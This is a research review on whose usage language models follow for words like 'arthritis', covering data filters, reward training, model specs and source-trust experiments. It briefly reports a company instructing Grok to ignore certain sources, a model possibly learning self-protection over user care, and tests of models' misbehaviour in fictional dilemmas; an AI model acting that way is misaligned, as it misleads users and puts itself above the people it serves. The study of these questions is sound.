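|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (GPT-3) | Correspondent, game developer | Home inspector, estate agent | News, film | Homes, property |
| Resembles Reddit-linked pages | Game developer, game designer | Home inspector, residential specialist | News, books | Property, homes |
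| Resembles pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent, mayor | Quilter, home inspector | News, clubs | Blogs, furniture and jewellery |
| Resembles Wikipedia (classifier) | Laureate, soprano | Wedding planner, home inspector | Research, film | Cleaning, homes |
| Predictable to a model of Wikipedia | Law clerk, litigator | Jewellery designer, lighting designer | Law, research | Fashion, online shops |
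| Gopher's rules on length, symbols and repetition | Counsellor, hypnotherapist | Jewellery designer, production designer | Law, blogs | Fashion, furniture and jewellery |
| English according to fastText | Christian, Catholic | Lighting designer, production designer | Blogs, books | Fashion, online shops |
| English according to CLD2 | Content strategist, home inspector | Laureate, disciple | Insurance, cleaning | Equipment, company products |
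| English according to CLD3 | Counsellor, celebrant | Lighting designer, production designer | Cleaning, yoga | Fashion, equipment |
| English according to langdetect | Witch, barista | Production designer, laureate | Blogs, books | Online shops, fashion |

The strict version of GPT-3's filter kept 38 per cent of correspondents' pages, and the lenient version dropped 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages, although home inspectors are experts on damp and faulty wiring. The correspondents' advantage probably comes from the reference texts. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the websites in OpenWebText supplied 75 per cent of its documents, and that the largest suppliers were British and American news organisations. Similarly, the filter that used only Reddit-linked pages kept 43 per cent of game developers' pages, which reflects what Reddit users like to read.

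Lucy and colleagues identified the words characteristic of each role and compared the pages that use many of them with the rest. Pages with more of this vocabulary scored higher only in roles that a quality filter already scored highly. In low-scoring roles, such as home inspector, the vocabulary made no difference or lowered scores further.

Pages of people in higher-prestige occupations scored slightly better on all five quality filters that use a model. But individuals' pages did better than organisations'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing. Gopher's rules dropped 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages and 28.3 per cent of organisations', partly because businesses publish short pages full of product names. The filters therefore don't consistently favour institutions over private people. In a regression that included the site's subject,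 continent, owner type and page length, many subjects had stronger effects than the owner's type or location, especially on the quality filters.

### Speakers who are the experts on their own language

Ordinary speakers are the authority on some kinds of usage. For example, African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, has its own grammar. The "be" in "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. Speakers of the variety know when that form is correct, and a professor who has only read about it may not.

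Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to look for African American Language in 12 collections of training text. It identified the variety in 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.007 per cent in the original RedPajama, and about 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. The researchers also ran 16 filters on web documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference text, so a filter with formal reference text does not always disfavour informal writing.

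The remaining text is also often not written by the people it seems to represent. Three native speakers with training in linguistics examined documents from C4, an early filtered version of Common Crawl. They judged that 51 per cent of the documents in which they found features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from company accounts that imitated the variety in advertisements. About 12 per cent of the C4 documents that the classifier had identified shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, whose language differs from how most speakers talk to a doctor or a chatbot. A model that learns African American Language from such text may therefore follow imitators of the variety as much as native speakers.

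The exact shares are uncertain because the classifier made many mistakes. The native speakers found features of the variety in only 23 per cent of the documents about which it was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. This suggests the true shares are lower still, unless the classifier also missed many genuine examples.

Developers also filter out toxic text, which affects who is mentioned in the training text, whoever wrote it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A list of sexual terms had flagged 77 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the flagged sentences they read. But toxicity filters remove much less text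 than quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied both kinds to sentences that name well-known people, whom they grouped by gender and origin into four groups. The toxicity filters removed at most 4 per cent of any group's sentences, while two quality filters removed 11 to 45 per cent.

### Experts, or writing that looks educated

A filter that doesn't measure expertise could still favour experts if they write in the style it selects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects a filter's scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, and scored both versions with three filters for educational quality. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's filter and by slightly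 more on the other two. Depending on the filter, between 5 and 7 per cent of pages rose from a score of 2 or below to the usual threshold of 3.

Some of this increase may be deserved, since a rewritten page can be easier to learn from. But when human annotators applied the FineWeb-Edu criteria to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the model whose ratings such filters imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz drew the pages from those whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

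Even a reference collection written entirely by experts would not guarantee that a filter selects text like theirs. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show why. If *p*_ref(*x*) is the probability of a document *x* in the reference collection and *p*_web(*x*) its probability on the unfiltered web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

*p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)).

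The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose patient leaflets make up 4 per cent of the reference and 2 per cent of the web, and glossaries make up 1 per cent of the reference and 0.1 per cent of the web. Leaflets score 0.67 and glossaries 0.91, although leaflets are four times as common in the reference. The filter therefore selects for text that is unusual on the web as well as typical of the reference. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, small models trained on the most strictly filtered text answered school science questions better. But with some references, they predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered web. The researchers conclude that these filters measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality.

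*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the same reference as *DataComp-LM* gave scores near zero to many well-written and informative pages. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise questions and answers, and so treated the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. It might score a rheumatologist's case report low for the same reason, since case reports aren't written as questions and answers either.

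There is also evidence that filters select for knowledge. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers read the 25 highest and 25 lowest documents in their filters' rankings and found the highest rich in knowledge and well structured, and the lowest badly written or uninformative. Hugging Face's model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57 per cent on a test of school science, against 46 per cent for one trained on the larger collection. Despite the instruction to concentrate on school-level knowledge, it was also better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but it was worse at predicting Reddit and 4chan. Such a model has learned less about how patients write on forums, so it will have less to draw on when a prompt imitates them.

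These results suggest that the filters favour people who explain things in tidy prose, whether or not they are experts. In Evans's terms, many of those people are consumers who pass on what producers have found out. For "arthritis" this probably works well enough, because people who explain a disease usually take its definition from a medical source. It works less well where the experts seldom write explanations, as with home inspectors, or where a supplement company writes them fluently. A stricter filter does not always help, since the comparison of registers found that opinion text could train a model as well as instructions did. None of these experiments measured how often a filter keeps laypeople's documents and how often it keeps specialists' documents about the same subject, which are the two rates the invented example depends on.

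### What developers disclose

Calculating the experts' share for a real model requires knowing what text it was trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one of the most open recent models, from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. A second stage used another 100 billion tokens, combining the best of that text with mathematics and code problems, questions and answers, and examples of following instructions. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a small open model, lists the examples used to train its filter to recognize good text. They include the same forum answers and instructions as in *DataComp-LM*, real educational materials, web pages that a language model had rated highly, and textbook-style passages that a language model had written.

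These accounts are unusually detailed, but they describe where the text came from rather than who wrote it. The category "web page", for example, includes both the rheumatologist's clinic site and the patient's online diary. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the origin of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque".

The companies behind the most widely used models have disclosed less. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports to find out how developers remove harmful text. They found no method mentioned in the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and only a few general sentences in the one on Google's Gemma. Developers had been more open a few years earlier, when some released both the filtered and the unfiltered text. The survey covered only the filtering of harmful text, and newer models have since replaced the ones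 it covered. If the companies disclose as little about their quality filters, outsiders can test this view only on open models.

### Text that models have rewritten

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite two projects that rewrote filtered pages in the style of Wikipedia. Others have models write new text. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a synthetic collection for Indian languages, some of it written under invented personas, in styles that include textbooks, stories, blog posts and Reddit posts. A Hindi post in that collection may read like a patient's account of her arthritis even though the patient is invented.

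Using a model to rewrite training text matters for the argument that a model's words refer because people used those words to refer to things. A person still wrote the original page, and the rewriting model resembles a copyist who changes the wording. If Grindrod is right that a model can be a consumer of names, the rewriting model is another link in the chain, and "arthritis" in its version refers to what it referred to in the original. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the rewritten words have no meaning of their own, so a second model trained on them can't get any meaning from them.

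Synthetic text is also a poor record of a community's practice. A layperson's wider use of "arthritis" remains an error as long as laypeople accept correction, but the patients in synthetic text are invented and can't accept or reject a doctor's correction. A million synthetic posts that placed arthritis in the thigh would show how one model uses the word, but would provide very little evidence about whether its public meaning was changing.

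A model that rewrites training text also influences which speakers the next model defers to. Suppose doctors changed their use of "arthritis" next year and health websites followed. A model trained before the change might treat the new usage as an error and restore the old one when rewriting the new pages, even if instructed to preserve the information. The next model would then defer less to doctors than if it had been trained on the original pages.

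Rewriting can also remove the clues that let a model tell one group of writers from another. Suppose that only specialists in the invented collection write in an encyclopedic style. If a model rewrites 45 of the 90 lay documents in that style without changing their claims, 45 of the 55 encyclopedic documents will apply "arthritis" to muscle pain. An encyclopedic prompt, which would have led to the expert use every time before the rewriting, will then lead to the lay use with a probability of 82 per cent.

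## The view that a model follows those who train it after pretraining

Training text affects which voices a model can imitate, and post-training largely determines which of them it uses to answer questions. On this view, the people who most influence how a chatbot uses words are those who write its example answers, rate its replies and draft its principles.

### Who takes part in post-training

A base model does not reliably answer questions. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, imagine asking one "What is landscaping?" The model might continue with more questions, such as "What is hiking?", or reply with an insult, as some people on the internet would. Training on a few dozen examples can be enough to teach it to follow instructions politely.

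According to Curl and colleagues, most post-training data comes from a small number of academics, industry researchers and data workers outside the United States, and a growing share comes from other language models. Developers also have raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those marks. The reward model can score far more answers than any group of people could read. Where ordinary raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one, developers may hire physicians, lawyers or other specialists. They can also have a language model judge the answers against written principles, which gives the people who wrote the principles some of the influence that raters would have had.

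A person who writes examples passes on her own vocabulary, while a rater only chooses among answers the model has already produced. Suppose one answer recommends stretches for arthritis in the calf, and another explains that a pain in the calf muscle isn't arthritis. A rater who shares the patient's mistaken belief that muscles can have arthritis may think the second answer dodges the question. A language model used as a rater learned the word "arthritis" from its own training text, so its choice depends partly on the people who wrote and selected that text.

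### How ratings change the probabilities

A model trained only to get high scores can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to like. The standard method therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch used earlier for pretraining. The model that achieves the best balance is

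π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β).

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is a complete answer. π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gave that answer before this stage, and π(*y*|*x*) is its probability afterwards. The reward *r*(*x*,*y*) is the answer's score, and is unrelated to the *r* that measured the strength of a clue in the prompt. β is a positive number that the developers choose, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers gives the probabilities.

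Suppose that a base model uses "arthritis" as experts do with a probability of 0.3 and as laypeople do with a probability of 0.7. Raters prefer the expert use, and the difference in reward, divided by β, is 2. The odds of the expert use were 3 to 7, and the reward multiplies them by e², or about 7.4:

(3/7) × 7.4 ≈ 3.2.

The probability of the expert use is about 0.76. If the raters had preferred the lay use by the same margin, it would have fallen to about 0.05.

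A reward changes the same odds as a quality filter, source weighting or a clue in the prompt. In the invented collection, filtering and repetition raised the odds of expert usage from 1/9 to 2. Raters with this preference would raise them further, to about 15, which is a probability of 94 per cent. But ratings have little effect on a use that the model hardly ever produces. If the expert use starts at one answer in a thousand, the reward divided by β has to be 6.9 higher for it than for the other use to make the two equally likely. If it starts at zero, no reward can raise it, because any multiple of zero is zero. The developers would first have to add examples that contain it.

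The raters don't need to agree for one use to win almost completely. Reward models usually rest on the assumption that when two answers differ in reward by *d*, raters prefer the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

A difference of 1 therefore means that raters choose the expert use 73 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the odds of the expert use are multiplied by about 22,000. The lay use, which won more than a quarter of the comparisons, would appear in about one answer in 10,000. Developers usually stop training before it gets that far, but training still shifts answers toward the majority use, as a low temperature does. The majority is now among raters' choices rather than passages in the training text.

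### Opinion surveys before and after post-training

Opinion polls can show whom this process favours, because they record how many people in each group give each answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues put about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American polls to nine models current in early 2023. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of the public who chose it. A perfect match scored 1, and the score was lower the further a model's probabilities would have to move along the scale of answers to match the public's.

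OpenAI's base model davinci scored about 0.79, and the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberals and to people with more education and higher incomes. Santurkar and colleagues noted that OpenAI had reported a similar profile for the workers who supplied its ratings.

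Post-training can lower a model's score without moving it towards unpopular opinions. If 60 per cent of the public answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a base model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 scores 0.9. A post-trained model that says yes 99 per cent of the time scores only 0.61, although yes is the majority's answer. Since text-davinci-003 typically put nearly all its probability on one answer, some of the fall in its score must come from this loss of variety. The change in which groups it resembled is better evidence of the raters' influence, but the company's instructions to its raters could also have produced that change.

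Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge models' answers to 30 political questions. People, even Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as leaning left. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to be neutral, people judged the answers to be more neutral. The study measured how people perceived the answers and included no base models for comparison, so it can't show that post-training caused the lean.

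Opinion surveys are also an imperfect guide to how people use words. People who disagree about whether taxes are too high usually mean the same thing by "tax". A model could acquire its raters' politics and still use nearly every word as the public does.

### What the written principles ask for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies give instructions that bear on whom a model should follow, but neither specifically discusses deference about words.

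OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) states that a model answering a factual question should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where a subject has several sides, the model should describe the significant views and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as with the widely accepted but poorly supported belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. On questions of fact, the emphasis on scientific support gives priority to the evidence. It gives much less guidance on what "justice" or "democracy" means, and weighing views by their acceptance still requires deciding whether to count acceptance among philosophers or among voters.

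One of OpenAI's examples separates what experts believe from how they talk. A user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. The approved answer names orthostatic hypotension, explains in everyday words that the body is struggling to adjust to a change of position, lists common causes, and says when to see a doctor. The rejected answer gives only the diagnosis. So the model should follow doctors on the facts but match its wording to the patient, as a good doctor would.

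On controversial subjects, the same edition tells the model to avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing someone. In the example, a model asked what a jirga is should call it a traditional council of elders and mention both its value to communities and the criticism of some of its rulings. It should not call it a tribal council that modern courts ought to replace. The views of people who hold jirgas therefore partly shape the model's description, even though outside legal specialists may disapprove.

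These were defaults, and developers and users could ask for another viewpoint. A company that sells herbal remedies, for example, could in principle have had a model write from its customers' viewpoint. OpenAI made an exception for ChatGPT, where third parties were not to introduce biases that would stop users from forming informed opinions.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier edition and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. Much of the new material concerns how the model should follow a user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the model to use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people intend, and to follow relevant social and professional norms. But a model that "privately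 decides what someone 'really' wants", in words Mowshowitz quotes, would be substituting its judgement for theirs.

A request for exercises for "the arthritis in my thigh" tests that balance. A model would take the words too literally if it sent exercises for arthritic joints, but silently treating the problem as a strained muscle would mean deciding for the user what is wrong. If Thuns is right that speakers want their words to have their public meanings, a model that is faithful to the user's intent must mention that arthritis affects joints and then help with the thigh. The model can then follow both the user and the doctors, at least if the user would accept the correction.

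Anthropic gives the model more room to disagree with experts. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and want it to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. This doesn't require Claude to defer to anybody, but most of a model's evidence about arthritis is what other people have written, so it still has to decide which of them to believe.

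Askell and colleagues also discuss tarot. If somebody asks what a card means, Claude may explain its meaning within the practice without addressing whether tarot predicts anything, which the user can ask about separately. The model then defers to tarot readers about the card's meaning but not about the future, so its deference is semantic and not epistemic. Askell and colleagues ask for more care with alternative medicine, where such an answer could do harm. Explaining what a practitioner means by "detoxifying" may leave a patient thinking that the treatment works.

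### The people behind the principles

Few people write these documents. The constitution lists five people by name, along with many other contributors. It also lists several Claude models as authors, so some of its language may come from earlier post-training. Anthropic's previous constitution, from 2023, listed principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026).

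In 2023 Anthropic also asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, from which the company drew up 75 principles (Anthropic 2023). The participants agreed on most statements, though they formed two distinct groups of opinion. One principle is to choose the response that is as reliable, honest and close to the truth as possible. On a medical question, a model that follows this rule will agree with doctors rather than with many of the people who voted for it. Laypeople can choose to have a model defer to experts, as Burge's patient does when he accepts his doctor's correction.

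A principle like this leaves the decision to somebody else, much as a quality filter does. If rheumatologists changed the definition of arthritis, OpenAI's instruction to follow the strongest scientific support would favour the new definition without anybody rewriting the instruction, whatever OpenAI's staff meant by the word. How well this works depends on whether the model, or the judge that scores its answers, can recognise who has scientific support.

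The documents also describe intentions, and Askell and colleagues accept that Claude's behaviour may not always match theirs. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how closely its models follow the Spec. The test has 596 prompts for 225 areas of behaviour, or fewer than three per area on average, which is enough to detect a general failure but not to show how a model uses a particular word.

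### Makers' choices and ordinary usage

Curl and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answers reflect its makers' choices and so are no guide to ordinary usage. They object to asking chatbots what the words of a law or contract ordinarily mean, but their argument applies more widely. Companies can change what a model says, and have commercial reasons to do so. They can write principles into its training, put hidden instructions before every conversation, or block some answers. In 2025, for example, observers found that xAI had instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources saying that the company's founder, Elon Musk, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering blamed an employee for making the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

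Curl and colleagues add that a company can distort usage without meaning to. Post-training is meant to make a model respond differently from the people who wrote its pretraining text, and a small and unusual group supplies much of its data. They think that this moves a model further from ordinary usage than any bias in the pretraining text does.

The evidence of deliberate control is mostly about what a model will assert or discuss. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini refused to suggest existing laws as inspiration for one aimed at OpenAI, but offered a European law when Curl and colleagues asked the same about Anthropic. Companies have the power to change how their models use any word, but none of these cases shows a company changing what an ordinary word covers. Most words are of no commercial interest, and if raters have no preference between two uses of "landscaping", the reward for both is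 the same and post-training leaves their odds unchanged.

The argument about unintended effects is harder to answer, because rewarding one trait can also reinforce others that occur with it. Suppose raters know nothing about arthritis but like calm, well-organised answers, and such answers tend to use the word "arthritis" as doctors do. Their preference for the style will then increase the expert use as well. If the friendly answers are the ones with the mistake, a preference for friendliness will increase the lay use. Usage can therefore shift without anyone choosing to change it. A user who sees only the finished model cannot measure the shift, but a researcher with access to the base model could at least compare the two.

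### The word "delve"

ChatGPT became known for using "delve" much more often than most people do. Curl and colleagues attribute this to the dialect of the people who supplied its post-training data. Many were Nigerian and Kenyan, and the word is more common in the formal and business English of those countries. If they are right, a few thousand workers changed the vocabulary of a program that hundreds of millions of people use.

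The explanation is correct only if the excess comes from post-training rather than pretraining, and if the workers wrote or rewarded the word because of the English they speak rather than for a reason that would apply to raters anywhere.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that had become more frequent in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using language models. They found no evidence that the models' training text or design explained the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with human feedback playing a role, but in an exploratory online experiment, people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), imitated the rating process used for human feedback and found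 that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words.

This is fairly good evidence that ratings can make a model overuse a word. It is much weaker evidence about dialect, since people often admire words in formal writing that they would never use themselves. The preference can also be slight. For a word to appear in ten times as many answers, the reward divided by β has to be only 2.3 higher for answers that contain it. If β is 0.1, raters need to choose the answer containing the word only 56 per cent of the time. A preference that slight could come from a dialect, from a general liking for polished prose, or from the word happening to appear in better answers.

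The dialect explanation would be easier to test with the other words. If "intricate" and "underscore" are no more common in Nigerian and Kenyan English than elsewhere, something else must have caused their rise, and it might explain "delve" as well. A more direct test would be to train separate copies of one base model on ratings from Nigerian, Kenyan and American workers, all given the same instructions and the same answers to compare. Until someone does this, the dialect explanation for "delve" remains a plausible guess.

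The overuse of "delve" is also a matter of frequency. ChatGPT uses the word in its ordinary sense, so the case shows that post-training can change how often a model uses a word, but leaves open whether it can change what the model applies the word to. Frequency is also easy to change back. OpenAI's 2025 Spec, in a passage about keeping instructions secret, gives the example of an instruction never to use "delve".

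### A change of knowledge or a change of voice

In the reward formula, post-training only raises and lowers the probabilities of answers that the model could already give. This suggests that post-training mainly selects which voice the model uses. Joshi and colleagues found that training on true answers to a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as training on true answers to four-fifths. Their result is consistent with this view, because so few examples could hardly have taught the model the facts it needed for the other questions.

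Even if post-training selects a voice, a chatbot can still write about arthritis as patients do when asked for a forum post. That alone would not count against its deferring to doctors, since a rheumatologist can also write a convincing patient in a novel. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions, which put a claim forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view, and they apply their standards of honesty only to sincere assertions. A base model has no such distinction, since every continuation is equally an imitation. Post-training gives a special position to the voice that answers when nobody has asked for a performance. A researcher can ask whose usage that voice follows, whether or not there are beliefs behind it.

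Training after pretraining can change more than a model's voice, because example answers can contain facts that were not in the pretraining text. If rheumatologists redefined arthritis next year, specialists could write examples with the new definition, and a model could learn it from them. The formula describes the best result for the prompts used in training, but not how far the learning extends to other prompts.

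Researchers at Anthropic have reported that training sometimes changes a model's behaviour beyond the cases it was trained on, and sometimes does not. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude in even narrow behaviour often has broad effects. They give the example of a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, which might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

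These findings are about conduct, and nobody knows whether they also hold for the meanings of words. If they do, correcting "arthritis" in a few hundred question-and-answer pairs might fix the answers to similar questions and little else, while training that explains why the meaning of a patient's word depends on medical usage might carry over to "migraine" and "flu". It would be easy to miss how little the corrections had changed. A model could correctly tell a user that arthritis doesn't occur in the calf, then summarise the same user's symptom diary for a doctor under the heading "arthritis of the calf".

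## Whether training teaches a model to trust some sources beyond their numbers

Filters, repetition and ratings favour expert usage only if someone designs them to. Pretraining could favour it on its own if a model learns from the text which sources to trust. Rheumatologists could then outweigh a larger number of patients, even in unfiltered, unweighted text.

Here, a model trusts journals more than forums if a statement in a journal changes its answers to neutral questions, such as "What is arthritis?", more than the same statement in a forum post would. A model can recognise every writer perfectly without meeting this definition, because it may describe arthritis one way in a journal article and another way in a forum post. To trust journals, it must also use what it learned from them when it isn't writing a journal article.

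In the invented collection, the odds of expert usage start at 1 to 9. If each specialist document counts for *w* times as much as a lay one, the odds become *w* to 9, so trust alone reverses the majority only when *w* is above 9. The quality filter in that example raised the odds to 6 to 9, after which any *w* above 1.5 would be enough.

### Sources with a track record

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that each described the same 60 fictitious chatbots. The outlets disagreed about what every chatbot did, such as whether it replied in German or always answered incorrectly. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions with no source attached, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then tested the base version of GPT-3 on what the other 20 chatbots did, for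 which the training text contained only the two conflicting reports.

For 20 of the chatbots, neither outlet's descriptions outnumbered the other's. The model sided with TechNews on 98 per cent of these chatbots when all the unattributed descriptions had agreed with TechNews, and on 92 per cent when three-quarters had. But the model could have done this just by learning that descriptions without a source repeat what TechNews says. In a harder version, the model had to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, and the early results were inconclusive.

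The model may also have learned in pretraining to trust the name "TechNews" on chatbots, since it chose that outlet 60 per cent of the time even when the two outlets were equally reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, avoided this problem by using random strings of letters as sources. They worked mainly with the open model Pythia 2.8B and with facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with an alias, such as "xyz", and wrote definitions that contained a six-character tag, the alias and the real name. They also wrote six questions about each person, on topics such as nationality and occupation.

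In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions of aliases along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with one tag were always right, so if one of them identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Those with the other tag were always wrong. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases without questions or answers. Some had each tag, and all were correct. Any difference in what the model learned from the two tags therefore had to come from how reliable each tag had been in the first stage.

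The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was small on questions like those in the first stage, and larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias. The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently, and the model learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well. The experiment concerns words as well as facts. A definition of "xyz" states whom the word names, so the model was, in a small way, relying on the source with the better record for what a word refers to.

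The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had expected this, because a model can detect a wrong definition only if it has some information about the person named. The effect also appeared weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it does not depend on anything learned from ordinary text.

A source's good record could outweigh the evidence in a particular case. When the tags predicted correctness 95 per cent of the time, the model learned more from a wrong definition with the reliable tag than from a right definition with the unreliable one. By analogy, a model might learn a medical journal's occasional mistake over a patient's accurate correction. When the tags did not predict correctness, the model ignored them and relied on whether each definition fitted the answers.

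One result does not fit this explanation. In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. If the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have learned less from definitions with the unknown tag. Yet when asked for the name behind an alias, it did better if the definition had carried the unknown tag than if it had carried the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain this. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, though that would account only for equal results with the other two tags. When they trained the model on both stages at once, it did better with the reliable tag than with the unknown one. In a real collection, discounting lay documents would help experts as much as trusting specialist documents, since halving the weight of every lay document has the same effect on the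 odds as doubling the weight of every specialist one.

It is also unclear how the model does this. The tag seems to act during training, by changing how far a definition shifts the model's later answers. In support of this, the parameter changes from a definition with the reliable tag were closer in direction to the changes from the matching questions and answers. The researchers also tested whether the model retrieves the tag each time it answers a question about an alias. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, and for definitions in the usual word order, the classifier could not tell which tag an alias had come with. If the tag does act during training, the model keeps what it learned from a trusted source but no usable record of the source, whereas Burge's patient could say which doctor had corrected him.

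### Newspapers, novels and social media

Real documents lack such tags, but they differ in style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects which claims a model favors. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with a different birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. One version appeared in five passages in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five passages in another style, such as a social media post's. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these passages, then gave it short, plain statements of both versions and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the version from a given style. A model with no preference would score 50%.

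| Comparison | Birth dates (%) | Employers (%) | Average of all five facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1 | 55.0 | 63.9 |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6 | 52.5 | 60.7 |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
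| Social media over novel | 52.9 | 45.8 | 50.2 |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones. Newspapers beat novels by about the same margin when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the result was not due to the statements sounding formal. Two Chinese models tested in Chinese also favoured newspapers over social media, by 57 and 60 per cent. Among Pythia models, the effect grew with size, reaching 77 per cent in one with 6.9 billion parameters.

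The tie between newspapers and scientific reports is the most relevant result for deference to experts. A scientist normally knows more about her own field than a journalist does, but the model did not favor the scientific style over the newspaper style. The averages also hide large differences between facts. The model strongly preferred the newspaper's birth dates but showed almost no preference on employers, and Li and colleagues do not explain why.

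The study always used five passages per person in each style, so it does not show how many informal passages would outweigh one formal passage. A preference for formal passages that holds in about six cases out of ten when the numbers are equal seems unlikely to hold when informal passages outnumber formal ones nine to one.

### Trust follows agreement

Li and colleagues think that models learn to prefer newspapers because other text agrees with newspapers more often than with novels. To test this, they began some biographies with the names of made-up newspapers from two groups, A and B. For one set of people, the training text also included biographies that named no source, most of which agreed with group A. Each person in another set had only two biographies, one from each group, and the two disagreed.

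When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference on the second set of people. As the biographies' support shifted towards group A, the model increasingly favoured group A's claims about people whom no neutral biography mentioned. It also learned a subtler clue in another version, where every biography cited the same publication and the two groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. These preferences grew over about ten passes through the text, then levelled off.

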